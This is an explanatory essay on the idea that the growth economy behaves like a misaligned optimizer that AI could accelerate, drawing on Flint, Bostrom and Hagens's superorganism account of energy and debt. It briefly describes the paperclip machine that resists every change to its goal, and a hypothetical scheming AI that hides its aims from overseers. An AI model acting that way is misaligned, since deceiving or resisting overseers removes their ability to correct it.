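# The growth economy as a misaligned optimizer that AI accelerates

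## The claim and the terms it uses

A number of writers on technology and ecology argue that the world economy has long behaved like the kind of machine that researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) fear humanity will one day build. The researchers worry about a system that pursues a goal with great competence and no regard for whatever stands in its way. These writers say the economy pursues profit and growth in this way, whatever the effects on people and the living world, and that no one in particular controls it. They argue that AI is now entering that economy and speeding it up.

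The *growth economy* is the world's linked firms, markets, banks and states, to the extent that they depend on rising output and seek it. The term covers a pension fund that can pay its members only if share prices keep rising, but not a village market that has sold the same quantity of cheese for two centuries.

Put like that, the argument sounds like a single thought. It contains three claims:

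1. The growth economy is already a misaligned optimizer.
2. AI strengthens it.
3. AI adds no new kind of danger.

Each of the three claims can be true or false without the others. The growth economy might wreck things that people value while AI does little to strengthen it, perhaps because the technology disappoints commercially, or because governments use it to catch polluters and charge them for the damage. Or AI might greatly strengthen an economy that serves people tolerably well, which would be good. Someone who is sure that markets are destroying the biosphere can also believe that AI brings a new kind of danger, such as a system that deceives its operators and slips out of their control. Even accepting all three claims is no reason to relax about AI, because a danger can become much worse without changing in kind.

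### What an optimizer is

The argument about the economy needs a definition of optimization that doesn't require a person, although in everyday speech the word suggests someone deliberately making something as good as possible. In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move into a small set of target states from any point in a much larger set of starting states, even when something disturbs it on the way. He calls the larger set the basin of attraction, which can be pictured as a valley whose slopes all lead down to the same floor.

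For example, a house, its boiler, its thermostat and the air inside can be treated as one system. The target set is a narrow band of temperatures around, say, 20 degrees, and the basin is every temperature from which the boiler can bring the house back to that band. If the air is at 12 degrees on a cold morning, the thermostat runs the boiler until the air reaches 20. If somebody then opens a window and the temperature drops, the boiler comes on again and returns the house to 20. The basin has an edge, because with every window open in a hard frost the boiler may never bring the house back to the target band. If the gas runs out, the house is no longer an optimizer.

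Many things fail Flint's test. If someone moves one billiard ball while the others are rolling, the balls stop in different places. A nudged satellite stays in its new orbit. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but doesn't bring back a drop that has got out.

A tree counts as an optimizer under Flint's definition. It grows towards its full size from a seed or a sapling, and often from a stump, and no part of it optimizes the rest. Flint thinks that people who look for a central mind with central intentions are projecting a doubtful picture of themselves onto the world. If he is right, the fact that nobody is in charge of the world economy is no objection to calling it an optimizer. The word then has to mean the whole system, people and machinery together, rather than a hidden part that gives the orders.

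The definition is broad, however. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley meets it, and arguably so does an epidemic. Flint therefore treats optimization as a matter of degree. A system is a stronger optimizer if it can absorb more kinds of disturbance, and larger ones. Adding a robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system stronger, because it can now cope with a fence across the slope, which gravity alone could not. By this definition, calling the economy an optimizer claims little. The claim that it is a strong optimizer that moves towards growth needs evidence from disturbances, such as whether output resumes its climb after a crash, a war or a carbon tax.

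Flint also compares systems by how easily someone could change their targets. Anyone can change a thermostat's target by turning its dial, but changing the shape of a tree's leaves would mean altering the genes in all its cells at once. Much of the politics of this subject depends on whether the economy is more like the thermostat or the tree. If taxes and laws work like a dial, ordinary government can correct a badly aimed economy, but if they work more like cutting a branch off a tree, the growth will come back somewhere else.

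The definition fits growth awkwardly in one respect, because a thermostat stops when it reaches its set temperature, while growth has no end point. The same problem arises in Flint's example of a person who works to make money. A bank balance has no upper bound, so the system has a direction but no end point. He still counts the person and the surrounding economy together as an optimizing system. That seems reasonable, and it lets "optimizer" cover anything that keeps to a narrow course and returns to it after a disturbance. But the target in his example is one person's bank balance. Billions of people who each push up their own balance do not necessarily form a system that moves towards greater total output. The claim about the economy depends on their doing so, which the definition cannot establish.

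### Objectives, proxies and misalignment

An optimizer's *objective* is the outcome it moves towards, whether or not anyone chose it. If an electrician wires a thermostat badly and the house always settles at 30 degrees, 30 is the objective, whatever the dial shows. An observer can identify the objective by watching what the system does, especially after something pushes it off course. Official statements of purpose are weak evidence of the objective, because a company can publish a charter about serving its community and still move towards profit quarter after quarter.

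A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for something that people value, as exam results are for learning and profit is for usefulness to customers. People use proxies because the real thing is hard to measure, and a decent proxy works well until people try too hard to improve it. A school that must raise its results can teach better or keep weak pupils out of the exam. Once it has made the easy improvements in teaching, excluding pupils becomes increasingly attractive, and parents can infer less about learning from the results. The forum post *Don't over-optimize things* attributes most harm of this sort to "better optimizing a worse proxy".

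The argument's main proxy is *gross domestic product* (GDP), the market value of all the final goods and services a country produces in a year. In *Economics for the future*, Nate Hagens (2020) points out that economists chose GDP in the 1930s to track economic activity, never as a goal. He argues that economies now pursue it anyway.

An optimizer is *misaligned* when pursuing its objective damages what the people it affects value. It can be misaligned without malice or ignorance. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gives Facebook as an example in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. The company is made up of human beings who all know that people enjoy meaningful friendships offline, but nothing in its incentives leads it to act on that knowledge.

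Misalignment also comes in degrees, so critics of the growth economy have to account for its benefits. According to figures Hagens cites, the average person in 2015 produced 14 times as much GDP as a person in 1800, and a good part of that increase went on food, heating and medicine that people badly wanted. A fair criticism has to concern the side effects of growth or the benefits of further growth. Hagens addresses both, listing the ecological damage at length and arguing that once people have met their basic needs, extra energy adds less and less to their well-being.

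### The paperclip maximizer

The dangerous machine in the comparison comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). The paper imagines a superintelligence, meaning an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Its well-meaning programmers have mistakenly given it the top goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It bears people no malice, but it resists every attempt to change that goal and turns first the whole earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories.

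Writers who compare the economy or the corporation to this machine borrow its single goal, its indifference to everything else, and its accumulation of resources. The machine gathers land and energy only because they help it make paperclips. Bostrom (2012), in *The superintelligent will*, argues more generally that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, since the same means serve many ends. Energy and raw materials are as useful for raising a share price as for making paperclips. But an economy might accumulate resources for a different reason. Bostrom's thesis is about agents that reason from ends to means, whereas firms may expand simply because the ones that failed to expand have gone out of business.

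The comparison between the economy and the paperclip machine is harder to extend to intelligence. In the same 2003 paper, Bostrom denies that corporations are superintelligences. He grants that they can do things no individual can, but says they are too loosely integrated to count as intellects and do much worse than a single human in many fields. Hagens would probably not object, since he calls the world economy mindless and likens it to an amoeba. The economy therefore resembles the machine in what it pursues and what it ignores, but not in how cleverly it acts. Much of the disagreement over whether AI brings a new kind of danger depends on that difference.

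### Terms from economics and energy

*Primary energy* is energy as people take it from nature, before any conversion, such as coal at the mine or crude oil at the well. Hagens puts the world's consumption in 2018 at a constant 17 trillion watts, with fossil fuels supplying over 80 percent. *Decoupling* means that output grows faster than the use of energy or materials. Decoupling is relative if primary energy use still rises, as when GDP grows by 3 percent and primary energy use by 2 percent, and absolute if primary energy use falls while GDP grows.

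An *external cost* is harm that a transaction causes to people outside it and that its price leaves out. For example, a power station sells electricity to a factory, and a family downwind pays for inhalers because of the pollution. Hagens accepts the concept but objects to the word "external". He writes that such damage may be external to market prices but is entirely internal to an economy that runs on fossil fuel.

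*Rebound* is the part of an efficiency saving that is lost because cheaper use leads to more use. Suppose a driver who burns 100 litres of petrol a month buys a car that needs 20 percent less per kilometre. She would save 20 litres if she drove the same distance, but driving is now cheaper, so she drives 10 percent further and burns 88 litres. She saves 12 litres instead of 20, a rebound of 40 percent. When rebound exceeds 100 percent, greater efficiency raises total consumption, which economists call the Jevons paradox. Hagens discussed it in 2023 with Daniel Schmachtenberger, a founding member of the Consilience Project, which aims to improve public reasoning. The notes to their episode of the podcast The Great Simplification, *Artificial Intelligence and The Superorganism*, list a 36 percent gain in efficiency since the 1990s and a 63 percent rise in energy use. Those figures alone don't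 establish the paradox, because population and incomes would have grown over those years anyway.

In a *competitive trap*, each party does something all of them would rather avoid, because anyone who abstains loses to those who don't. For example, every captain in a fishing port may want the stock to recover, but a captain who stays ashore leaves the fish to the others and still owes the bank for the boat. Writers on AI often call this Moloch, and the podcast notes also use the name. Hagens writes of "social traps", a broader category in which short-term social pressure leads people to act against their own long-run interest and everyone else's. A household that buys a bigger car to keep up with the neighbours is in a social trap but not a competitive one, because no rival would have ruined it for keeping the old car.

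### Who holds what

Few people believe all three claims. In a 2020 paper, Hagens argues that the economy is a misaligned optimizer, which he calls a superorganism. His argument is based on human psychology, energy and debt, and does not depend on AI.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang used the likeness between capitalism and superintelligent AI to question the fear of superintelligence. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), he suggested that technology entrepreneurs had imagined a devil that behaves as they do. He said in a later interview, reported in the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it. Of the writers here, he comes nearest to claiming that AI adds no new kind of danger, though his statement covers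 only most fears about technology.

In his December 2017 talk *Dude you broke the Future*, the novelist Charles Stross used corporations as a guide to how AI will behave. He called them "slow AIs", as Boing Boing (2017) reported. Corporations have caused a good deal of trouble, so someone who reasons this way can expect AI to do the same.

The claim that AI strengthens the growth economy entered Hagens's work with the 2023 conversation. Neither he nor Schmachtenberger seems to think AI is otherwise harmless. The summary on The Great Simplification says that AI adds to existing risks as well as accelerating them, and Schmachtenberger suggests Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone, for further viewing.

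The most disputed of the three claims is that AI adds no new kind of danger, and some of its critics accept much of the comparison. Alexander, replying to Chiang on Slate Star Codex, agrees that corporations and future superintelligences are both non-human optimizers and will resemble each other in some ways, but he denies that this is reassuring. He remarks that stars resemble fusion power plants, yet nobody concludes from this that the future will contain no fusion power. This is a good argument against inferring safety from resemblance, but, as some of his readers complained at the time, it gives little independent reason to expect dangerous AI. Settling the matter requires comparing what corporations and AI systems can do.

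## Hagens's account of the economy as a superorganism

Hagens was lead editor of The Oil Drum, a website about energy supplies, before he taught a seminar on the human predicament at the University of Minnesota. In his 2020 paper, he tries to explain why energy use and carbon emissions kept reaching new records after decades of warnings and agreements. He argues that individual appetites lead, through a series of causes, to a world economy that nobody, in his view, controls. Some steps in this argument are much stronger than others.

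### Appetite and surplus

In Hagens's account, people try to recreate the feelings that accompanied success for their ancestors, and several of those feelings now increase consumption. People care about rank, and Hagens cites research in which a person's income rank predicts life satisfaction, while absolute income does not. People therefore continue to compete for rank even when everyone gets richer. They also seek novelty. A stock trader's brain responds to a winning trade much as a chimpanzee's responds to finding a nut, but the chimpanzee stops searching when it is full, and nothing similar stops the trader. People also favour the present over the future. In an experiment Hagens cites, 75 percent chose fruit over chocolate when planning a snack for next week, while 70 percent chose chocolate for today.

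These drives are far older than economic growth, and Hagens argues that farming harnessed them to it. The climate became warmer and more stable from about 11,000 years ago, and people took up agriculture independently in at least seven parts of the world. A farming group could grow more than it immediately needed, and the surplus fed people who didn't farm, such as soldiers and officials. Groups that cooperated had always tended to beat groups that didn't, and now they cooperated to produce more surplus, which they counted first in grain and later in money.

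### Oil counted in workers

Sunlight, by way of crops, wood and animals, limited what early societies could produce. Fossil fuel lifted that limit, and Hagens estimates by how much. He puts the work in a barrel of crude oil at 1,700 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and the work of a manual labourer at 0.6 kWh a day, so a barrel equals about 2,800 working days, or a little over 11 years at 250 days a year. Engines waste much of their fuel as heat, so he treats the human body as 2.5 times as efficient at turning energy into work, which cuts the figure to about 4.5 years per barrel. He says the world uses fossil fuel equivalent to 110 billion barrels of oil a year. At 4.5 years each, that comes to about 500 billion "workers", compared with some 4 billion human ones.

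Hagens's figure of 110 billion barrels looks too high given his other figures. An economy that runs at a constant 17 trillion watts uses about 149 trillion kWh a year. If fossil fuels supply 80 percent of that, they amount to about 70 billion barrels at 1,700 kWh each, which is equivalent to the labor of about 315 billion human workers. That is still nearly 80 times the human workforce, so the correction barely weakens his point.

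The definition of a "worker" matters more. The sum measures only physical work, such as lifting, hauling and turning things. It leaves out the driver's skill, the engine's design, and the coordination of fuel, parts and people, without which a barrel of oil does no useful work.

The sum also doesn't count the labour that machines save, as Hagens's own example of a dairy farm shows. Milking one cow by hand takes 120 hours a year. A simple electric machine cuts this to 27 hours and uses 1,100 kWh. The 93 hours saved are about 12 working days, and a labourer who does 0.6 kWh of physical work a day would do about 7 kWh in that time. The machine therefore uses over 150 kWh to replace each kWh of muscle, and Hagens writes that most industrial processes use hundreds or thousands of fossil calories for each human calorie they replace. At the dairy's ratio, the 500 billion workers become roughly 8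 billion. One farm task is a poor basis for a world total, but the gap is so wide that the 500 billion can only describe the size of the energy flow. It is of little use for estimating how many people would have to take over if the fuel ran out.

Hagens's dairy example shows the importance of energy more convincingly than his army example does. He estimates that an hour of milking is worth $5 by hand, $19 with a simple machine and $25 with a fully automatic one, if electricity costs five cents per kWh. The extra money may go to the owner, the workers or the customers. But if energy costs double or triple, much of the gain disappears, and industries such as aluminium and air travel can become unprofitable.

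### Credit and the future

Almost everything people buy takes energy to make or deliver, so Hagens calls money a claim on energy. These claims can grow faster than the energy supply. When a bank grants a mortgage, it credits the borrower's account with new money rather than lending out somebody's savings, and no extra energy has to be produced first. By the same reasoning, debt is a claim on future energy. In his figures, debt grew faster than GDP in every year from 1965, both in the United States and worldwide.

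He illustrates the effect with an imaginary oil field. Cheap loans let the company drill in places that would otherwise lose money. Production rises for some years, then falls more steeply than it would have without the loans, because credit has brought forward the extraction and consumption of oil the company would otherwise have sold later.

This is literally true of an oil field but less true of a haircut. A customer who buys a haircut on credit uses a barber's time today, and the lender forgoes something today to make that possible, so the loan doesn't use up a future haircut. A loan can even reduce later energy use, as when a family borrows to insulate its house. Credit therefore speeds up the depletion of resources that people can use only once, and its other effects depend on what the borrowers buy.

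### The starling flock

To explain how billions of separate lives add up to one pattern, Hagens compares the economy to a flock of starlings. He gives three rules for the birds and three for people, which don't correspond row by row:

| A starling | A person in the modern economy |
|---|---|
| Do what your neighbour does | Work with others, in families, firms and nations, to gain a financial surplus |
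| Don't get too close | Do what the culture approves of |
| Fly towards the centre | Spend the surplus on comfort and fun, within what the culture accepts |

Hagens argues that nobody sets out to run a civilization on 17 trillion watts. People look for work, fit in and spend their wages, and together these actions produce an economy that uses that much energy. This energy use is *emergent*, meaning that it arises from how individuals respond to one another and belongs to no single one of them. The shape of a starling flock is also emergent, because the birds produce it by responding to one another without knowing the shape or trying to produce it.

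The comparison makes the economic claim look better supported than it is. Hagens takes the bird rules from Craig Reynolds, who programmed simulated birds with such rules in 1987 and watched them flock, a result anyone can reproduce. Hagens doesn't put his three human rules into a model, so he hasn't shown in the same way that they produce endless growth rather than a comfortable economy of constant size. Two of the three rules also depend on culture. Hagens remarks that a Tibetan monk may find comfort in sitting on a wooden bench all day, and a world of such monks could follow all three rules while using very little oil.

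His chain has one more link, *downward causation*, in which the needs of the global economy shape how people behave. A pension fund that has promised its members an income needs returns of 7 or 8 percent a year, so its managers favour companies that expand. The directors of those companies learn to expand, and schools prepare children for jobs in them. On this view, acquisitiveness is partly a product of the economy as well as one of its causes. The idea is important to his account because it explains why people who dislike the outcome keep contributing to it.

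### A forager that cannot plan

Hagens remarks in passing, "In principle a superorganism could be super intelligent but ours is not," a point that bears on the comparison with AI. He compares the economy to an amoeba, which moves by tropisms, automatic movements towards or away from a stimulus such as light or food. He thinks that the more people take part in a decision, the more it resembles such a movement.

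Hagens's forager has no model of anyone else or of the future. It therefore differs greatly from the scheming AI in discussions of AI risk, which would understand its overseers, hide its aims from them and wait until it could act safely. A company's managers can hide emissions data from a regulator, but then the managers are scheming, and the economy around them remains mindless.

The difference affects which dangers to expect. A mindless forager cannot deceive anyone about where it is going, and Hagens thinks the economy will keep seeking more energy until fuel or credit runs out. He also writes that the superorganism has its own survival instincts, which override individual people. That is hard to reconcile with mindlessness unless "instinct" means no more than an amoeba's recoil from acid. In that sense, the claim is only that the economy returns to growth after a disturbance, as an optimizer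 would.

### Lotka, Odum, Gowdy and King

The energy half of the theory comes from ecology. Hagens draws on Alfred Lotka's work from the 1920s on energy and natural selection for the idea that an organism with a larger energy surplus has an advantage in growth, reproduction and defence. He takes the maximum power principle from the ecologist Howard Odum. It holds that systems that capture the most useful energy per unit of time generally outcompete the rest. Hagens's example is an oak, which grows the number of leaves that captures the most sunlight for the tree's own use, rather than a single leaf or a hundred thousand.

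The principle applies only where there are competitors. An oak's neighbours will shade it out if it grows too few leaves, but the world economy has no neighbours. Hagens can answer that selection happened earlier, when growing societies displaced others, and that it still happens among firms and nations. But then the pressure to expand comes from rivalry inside the economy, and the rivals, unlike oaks, could in principle agree to relax it.

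The social half comes largely from the economists John Gowdy and Lisi Krall. In *The ultrasocial origin of the Anthropocene* (2013), they argue that human society began to function as a single unit that produces economic surplus during the agricultural revolution, which they date to some 8,000 years ago. *Ultrasocial* societies, such as those of ants and termites, have a full division of labour, in which specialists eat food that others gather.

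Carey King, an energy researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, gave a similar account in his 2020 book, *The Economic Superorganism*. He compares competing stories about energy and growth and examines how far physical limits constrain them. Hagens had already used King's finding that energy's share of the cost of running the economy fell for five centuries, reached a low in 1999 and then began to rise.

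### Is a society an organism?

Hagens borrows a loose definition of a superorganism, roughly a set of agents who act together to produce something that the group as a whole governs. An orchestra is one example. He also compares an economy's energy use to an animal's. An animal's energy use rises with its mass to the power of three quarters, and he cites work in which an economy's energy use rises in the same way with GDP, so that doubling GDP raises energy use by about 68 percent. Roads and pipelines branch somewhat like blood vessels, and networks of similar shape may well scale similarly, but that would not show whether the economy has interests of its own.

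Biological critics have concentrated on Gowdy and Krall. An ant colony comes close to being an organism because most of its workers never breed, so natural selection acts largely on the colony. People, however, breed, quarrel, cheat and emigrate for their own reasons. Sheskin, Lambert and Baumard (2016) propose that large societies grew because they offer individuals a better "biological market", with more potential partners for cooperation. On this view, a weaver's move to the city can be explained by the buyers there, without reference to the city's needs. They add that many of the harms Gowdy and Krall point to, such as patriarchy, are not costs in evolutionary terms, since they can ruin lives without reducing the number of descendants. Stith and Vigil (2016), in *Does ultrasociality really exist*, accept that comparisons with other species can be useful but question the category of ultrasociality.

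Hagens could concede nearly all of this. A bakery that must cut costs because its rivals have done so is under pressure from the system, whether or not the system is alive. But his argument requires that pressure. If people and governments could stop growth fairly easily and chose not to, "superorganism" would be an exaggerated name for a popular preference. Much therefore depends on what, if anything, compels an economy to grow, and Hagens attributes much of that compulsion to debt.

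### Whether debt forces growth

When a bank lends $100 at 5 percent interest, it creates the $100 but not the $5 the borrower owes in interest. Paying that $5 seems to require another loan, then a larger one, and so on. Hagens lists this missing interest among the things that now intensify the drive to grow. Positive Money, which campaigns for monetary reform, calls interest-bearing debt a *growth imperative*, meaning that it makes growth necessary whatever people want.

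At least on a small scale, the borrower can pay the interest because the same dollars can be used many times over, provided that those who receive them spend them. Suppose the borrower is a baker who pays in instalments. The bank passes the money on to its staff and shareholders, they buy bread with it, and the baker can use it to pay the next instalment.

Jackson and Victor (2015), in *Credit creation and the ‘growth imperative’*, checked whether the answer holds for an entire economy. They built a computer model with households, firms, banks, a government and a central bank, in which every payment by one party is income to another, and used figures typical of Canada and Britain. Banks charge 5 percent on loans, pay 1 percent on deposits and hold safe assets worth 8 percent of their lending. GDP starts at $2 trillion and, in the basic run, stays there. When consumers briefly cut their spending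 by 5 percent, growth swings below zero, then above it, and gradually settles back to zero. Random yearly changes of up to 2.5 percent in consumer spending leave the long-run growth rate at about zero. Jackson and Victor also report that a growing economy in the model can slow to zero growth without crashing, and that increasing government spending in bad years helps to steady it.

The result depends on firms paying out all their profits, apart from what they need to replace worn-out equipment, and on households in the steady state spending all their after-tax income. Jackson and Victor acknowledge that if firms kept more and invested it, growth would follow. They deliberately removed the other causes of growth to test whether interest alone could force it, and found that it could not, so it would be unfair to say that they assumed their conclusion. But an economy that met these strict conditions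 would be unlike any existing one.

Richters and Siemoneit (2017) examined five models in *Consistency and stability analysis of models of a monetary growth imperative*. They found that a stable state without growth or net saving is possible at positive interest rates if people spend a large enough fraction of their wealth, and that this fraction rises with the interest rate. For example, someone earning 5 percent on $1 million has to spend about $50,000 a year to keep the fortune, and what other people owe, from growing. Richters and Siemoneit conclude that any instability comes from people's decisions and that the structure of money doesn't make it inevitable. But the decision in question is rich people's decision to save, which they are reluctant to change.

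In the accounting model of *The role of interest in the unsustainability of growth* (2023), zero growth is also possible when a creditor lends out her interest income instead of spending it. GDP stays constant while the debt compounds. At 5 percent interest and with negligible bank fees, the debt doubles about every 14 years. If the fees are not negligible, they take a growing share of the fixed GDP, and the debtor has less and less to live on. The books balance each year, but the arrangement is unsustainable and looks much like the mounting debt that worries Hagens.

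Mathias Binswanger, the main economist on the other side, defends in *The growth imperative revisited* (2015) his earlier finding that firms as a whole make losses once growth falls below a positive threshold. In his model, banks keep part of their profits as a safety buffer, which removes money that firms would otherwise have earned. If banks paid out all their profits, the threshold could fall to zero. Richters and Siemoneit object that this type of model gives no reason why the buffer should grow when lending does not, since 8 percent of a constant stock of loans is a constant amount. They seem to be right on this point, and the banks in Jackson and Victor's model do hold such a buffer without any growth. A reply on the website Resilience objects that Jackson and Victor leave out housing, although rising house prices encourage banks to lend on mortgages, which make up over half of bank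 lending.

So interest does not force growth by itself. Lawn (2025), in *Growth is always a choice and never an imperative*, denies that there is any compulsion, while agreeing with Hagens that continued growth is ecologically unsustainable. That goes too far, because stopping growth is costly for an economy that has already borrowed heavily in the expectation of it. Take a government that owes a full year's GDP at 3 percent interest. If GDP grows by 3 percent, the debt stays the same size relative to GDP as long as taxes cover all other spending. If growth stops, taxes must exceed other spending by 3 percent of GDP every year to keep the ratio from rising. Jackson, in *Public debt and the post-growth challenge*, finds that stabilising public debt will be hard at any rate of growth, though more flexible monetary and fiscal policy would help.

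Employment may explain the compulsion to grow better than interest does. If each worker produces 2 percent more every year and total output stays flat, employers need about 18 percent less labour after ten years. Unless people share out the remaining work, many lose their jobs. Richters (2020), in a dissertation that includes further work with Siemoneit, argues that the growth imperative arises because firms must adopt new technology to keep up with their rivals, the technology displaces workers, and governments pursue growth to re-employ them. This competitive trap would operate even if all loans were interest-free.

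### Stone Age minds or modern institutions

A further objection is that human drives, the first link in the chain, cannot by themselves explain rapid growth, because they have been much the same for 300,000 years and rapid growth began only about two centuries ago. Green House's *Why capitalist economies need to grow* (2014) argues that critics of growth often treat it as a personal failing, an "addiction" or a "spell", and so neglect what capitalism requires to keep going. Hagens often uses the language of addiction.

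Gowdy, one of Hagens's own sources, agrees with the objectors. His later book, *Ultrasocial* (2021), blames the adoption of agriculture, not human nature, for environmental destruction and extreme inequality. Hagens opens his paper with E. O. Wilson's remark that humanity combines palaeolithic emotions with medieval institutions and godlike technology. The opening chapter of Gowdy's book, *Ultrasocial origin of our existential crisis*, calls a similar remark of Wilson's misleading, on the grounds that the fault lies with the civilization rather than the emotions.

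Hagens has a partial reply, because he says that economic organization has changed and people have not. Institutions then explain why there is so much advertising and cheap credit, and people respond to both so readily because of their drives. This is sensible, but it makes the psychology much less important to the argument than Hagens suggests by starting with it.

Hagens's account also leaves out power. He writes that nobody is to blame for the trap and that everybody is complicit. But by his own figures an American uses 20 times as much energy as a Filipino, and a farmhand has little say in whether the savings from a milking machine go to wages or to the owner. A few people can have far more influence over the economy than the rest even if no one controls all of it. If they do, laws on ownership, taxes and campaign money may accomplish more than a better understanding of dopamine. The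 2019 paper in Richters's dissertation similarly recommends redistributing unearned gains and setting legal limits on resource use.

### Predictions and preparation

Hagens does not expect the world to grow its economy while also solving climate change or replacing fossil fuels with low-carbon energy. Nor does he expect voters to choose en masse to leave carbon in the ground, or leaders to prepare for the end of growth before it arrives. He expects renewable energy to add to fossil energy, as coal once added to wood, and notes that people burn more wood today than they did at the start of the industrial revolution. He also expects more credit, weaker environmental rules, and politicians who promise a return to better times. He thinks governments may hand out a basic income to keep the peace, which would help people with low incomes but raise demand for energy and harm other species.

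Energy statistics will show whether the prediction about renewables is correct. The political predictions are weaker tests of the theory. If no government gives up growth voluntarily, that could be because a superorganism overrides its members, but it could equally be because most voters like higher incomes. The historical evidence is also ambiguous. Green House's *Growth capitalism and green economy* points out that capitalism outlasted the depression of the 1930s, Japan's long stagnation and the slump in Europe after 2008, so it can evidently survive for years without growth. But the slumps also prompted efforts to restore growth, and Keynesian economic management, which came out of the 1930s, succeeded.

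Hagens would like societies to plan a contraction, settling on a lower level of energy use and using their best remaining fossil fuel to build renewable infrastructure. He doesn't think they will do this. He expects a lack of cheap energy and sound credit to force the contraction, and he mostly asks people to prepare by strengthening social support, taxing non-renewable resources, shrinking speculative finance, setting upper and lower limits on incomes, and having blueprints ready for when a crisis makes them acceptable. In the meantime, individuals and small groups can work outside the superorganism or alongside it.

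He adds, as reassurance, that a 30 percent fall in American GDP would return GDP per person to its 1990s level, and a 50 percent fall to its 1973 level, and that life was tolerable in both periods. But Americans in the 1990s had debts, pensions and jobs that matched their incomes, whereas a country that fell back to that level would still owe what it had borrowed when it was richer. When American output fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933, it returned to a level within living memory, but that didn't help the unemployed. Hagens accepts that a global depression is likely, which is why much of his remedy is preparation for one.

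## How closely economic growth is tied to energy use

Hagens expects scarcer energy to end growth. That follows only if an economy can't grow without using more energy. Saying that growth "depends on energy" can mean that energy use and GDP have risen together, that energy use has to rise whenever GDP does, or that extra energy produces most of growth while labour, machinery and knowledge produce only the remainder. Hagens makes all three claims. The first is well supported, but much of his evidence for the other two shows only that energy use and GDP have risen together.

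### A correlation of 99.4 percent

Hagens writes that as world GDP rises, energy use must rise "in lockstep". He reports a correlation of 99.4 percent between the two from 1965 to 2012. He also reports that the energy used per dollar of world GDP fell from 11 megajoules to 8 over the same years, a fall of 27 percent, or about 0.7 percent a year. These figures are compatible because a correlation measures how closely points lie to a straight line, not how steep the line is.

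If GDP grew by exactly 3 percent a year for those 47 years and energy use by only 1 percent, GDP would end up four times as large and energy use 1.6 times as large, and a dollar of output would take 60 percent less energy than at the start. The correlation between the two series would still be 99.3 percent. Almost any two quantities that climb steadily for decades will correlate this strongly. Testing whether energy use grows unusually fast in the years when GDP does would be more informative, though even that wouldn't establish which of them drives the other.

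Hagens calls the relative decoupling since 1965 negligible, citing work that puts it at 0.5 percent a year, but small yearly rates add up. The Energy Institute, a professional body for people who work in energy, reports in its *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) that world energy demand has risen sixfold in 75 years while the economy has grown 14-fold. A unit of output therefore takes less than half the energy it once did. Even so, efficiency has come nowhere near stopping the rise in energy demand.

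Hagens's claim that energy use and GDP grow in lockstep also conflicts with the three-quarter power rule he uses later in the same paper. Lockstep growth means that 5 percent more GDP needs 5 percent more energy, but under the power rule it needs only 3.7 percent more (1.05^0.75 ≈ 1.037). The power rule is closer to the historical record. It implies that a 14-fold rise in output takes about 7.2 times the energy, while the actual increase was sixfold. It fits recent years less well, as the 2025 figures below show.

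### Thirty years against ten thousand

Hagens opens the paper by claiming that if the world economy keeps growing by about 3 percent a year, people will use as much energy and materials in the next 30 years or so as in the past 10,000. The reasoning behind such claims is sound. Consumption that grows by 3 percent a year doubles in a little over 23 years, and if it has always grown at that rate, people consume as much in each doubling period as in all the earlier ones put together.

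Checking the claim for energy requires only a rough total for the past. The Energy Institute puts world energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). A sixfold rise since 1950 implies about 100 exajoules in that year, and growth from 100 to 600 at a constant percentage rate adds up to about 21,000 over the 75 years. Historians estimate around 20 exajoules for 1800, nearly all of it from wood and other plant matter. The same calculation gives about 7,500 for the years from 1800 to 1950, bringing the total since 1800 to about 28,400 exajoules.

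The growth rate averaged 1.4 percent a year over the decade before 2025, according to *Global Energy Review 2026 Key findings* (Dodds, 2026), which reproduces a release from the International Energy Agency (IEA). The IEA compiles energy statistics for governments.

| Yearly growth in energy use | Energy used in the next 30 years | Years needed to match the total since 1800 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent, the same as GDP | 29,400 exajoules | 29 |
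| 1.4 percent, the recent average | 22,500 exajoules | 36 |

The claim is about right if energy use grows as fast as GDP, which is disputed, and too high if energy use keeps growing at its recent rate. Both waiting times are somewhat too short, because energy use grew faster in the 1950s and 1960s than it does now, which makes the true total since 1950 larger than steady growth implies, and because the sum leaves out the wood people burned before 1800. Even at the slower rate of 1.4 percent a year, people would use about as much energy in the next 30 years as in the past 75.

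### Does energy cause growth?

Economists usually express the importance of energy as an *output elasticity*, the percentage by which output rises when energy use rises by 1 percent while labour and machinery stay the same. Growth can then be divided up as follows:

growth of output = α × growth of capital + β × growth of labour + γ × growth of energy + a remainder

Here α, β and γ are the three elasticities. Economists usually attribute the remainder to technical progress. In the standard theory of competitive firms, γ equals energy's share of costs. A bakery, for example, should keep buying energy until the last dollar of energy brings in one more dollar of bread. If its energy spending is then 5 percent of revenue, 1 percent more energy raises output by only 0.05 percent, so energy can't explain much growth.

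The physicist Reiner Kümmel and the economist Dietmar Lindenberger deny that the elasticity has to equal the cost share. They use this production function:

y = y₀ · e · exp[a(2 − (l + e)/k) + ac(l/e − 1)]

Here y is output, y₀ is output in a base year, and k, l and e are capital, labour and energy relative to that year. a reflects how effectively the capital stock is working, and c reflects how much energy that stock would need if it were fully automated. Hagens reports their finding that energy input explains over 60 percent of economic productivity in Japan and Germany. Citing Robert Ayres and colleagues, he adds that the link would be considerably stronger for the whole world, because rich countries have moved much of their energy use abroad.

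Kümmel and Lindenberger argue that firms can't combine inputs in any proportion they like. A haulier can't get more deliveries out of a lorry by supplying more diesel than the engine can burn, and he can't replace the driver with diesel until self-driving lorries exist. Because of such limits, the price of diesel may be far below what it contributes to output.

This is a reasonable objection to the textbook rule, but it doesn't establish that the true figure is 60 percent. Capital, energy and output have risen together for decades, which makes it hard to separate capital's contribution from energy's. A statistical fit may attribute growth to energy when better machines caused it. Growth also raises energy use, since people who become richer for any reason buy bigger houses and heat them. Kümmel and Lindenberger also allow a and c to change over time, which makes a close fit easier to achieve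 and less impressive.

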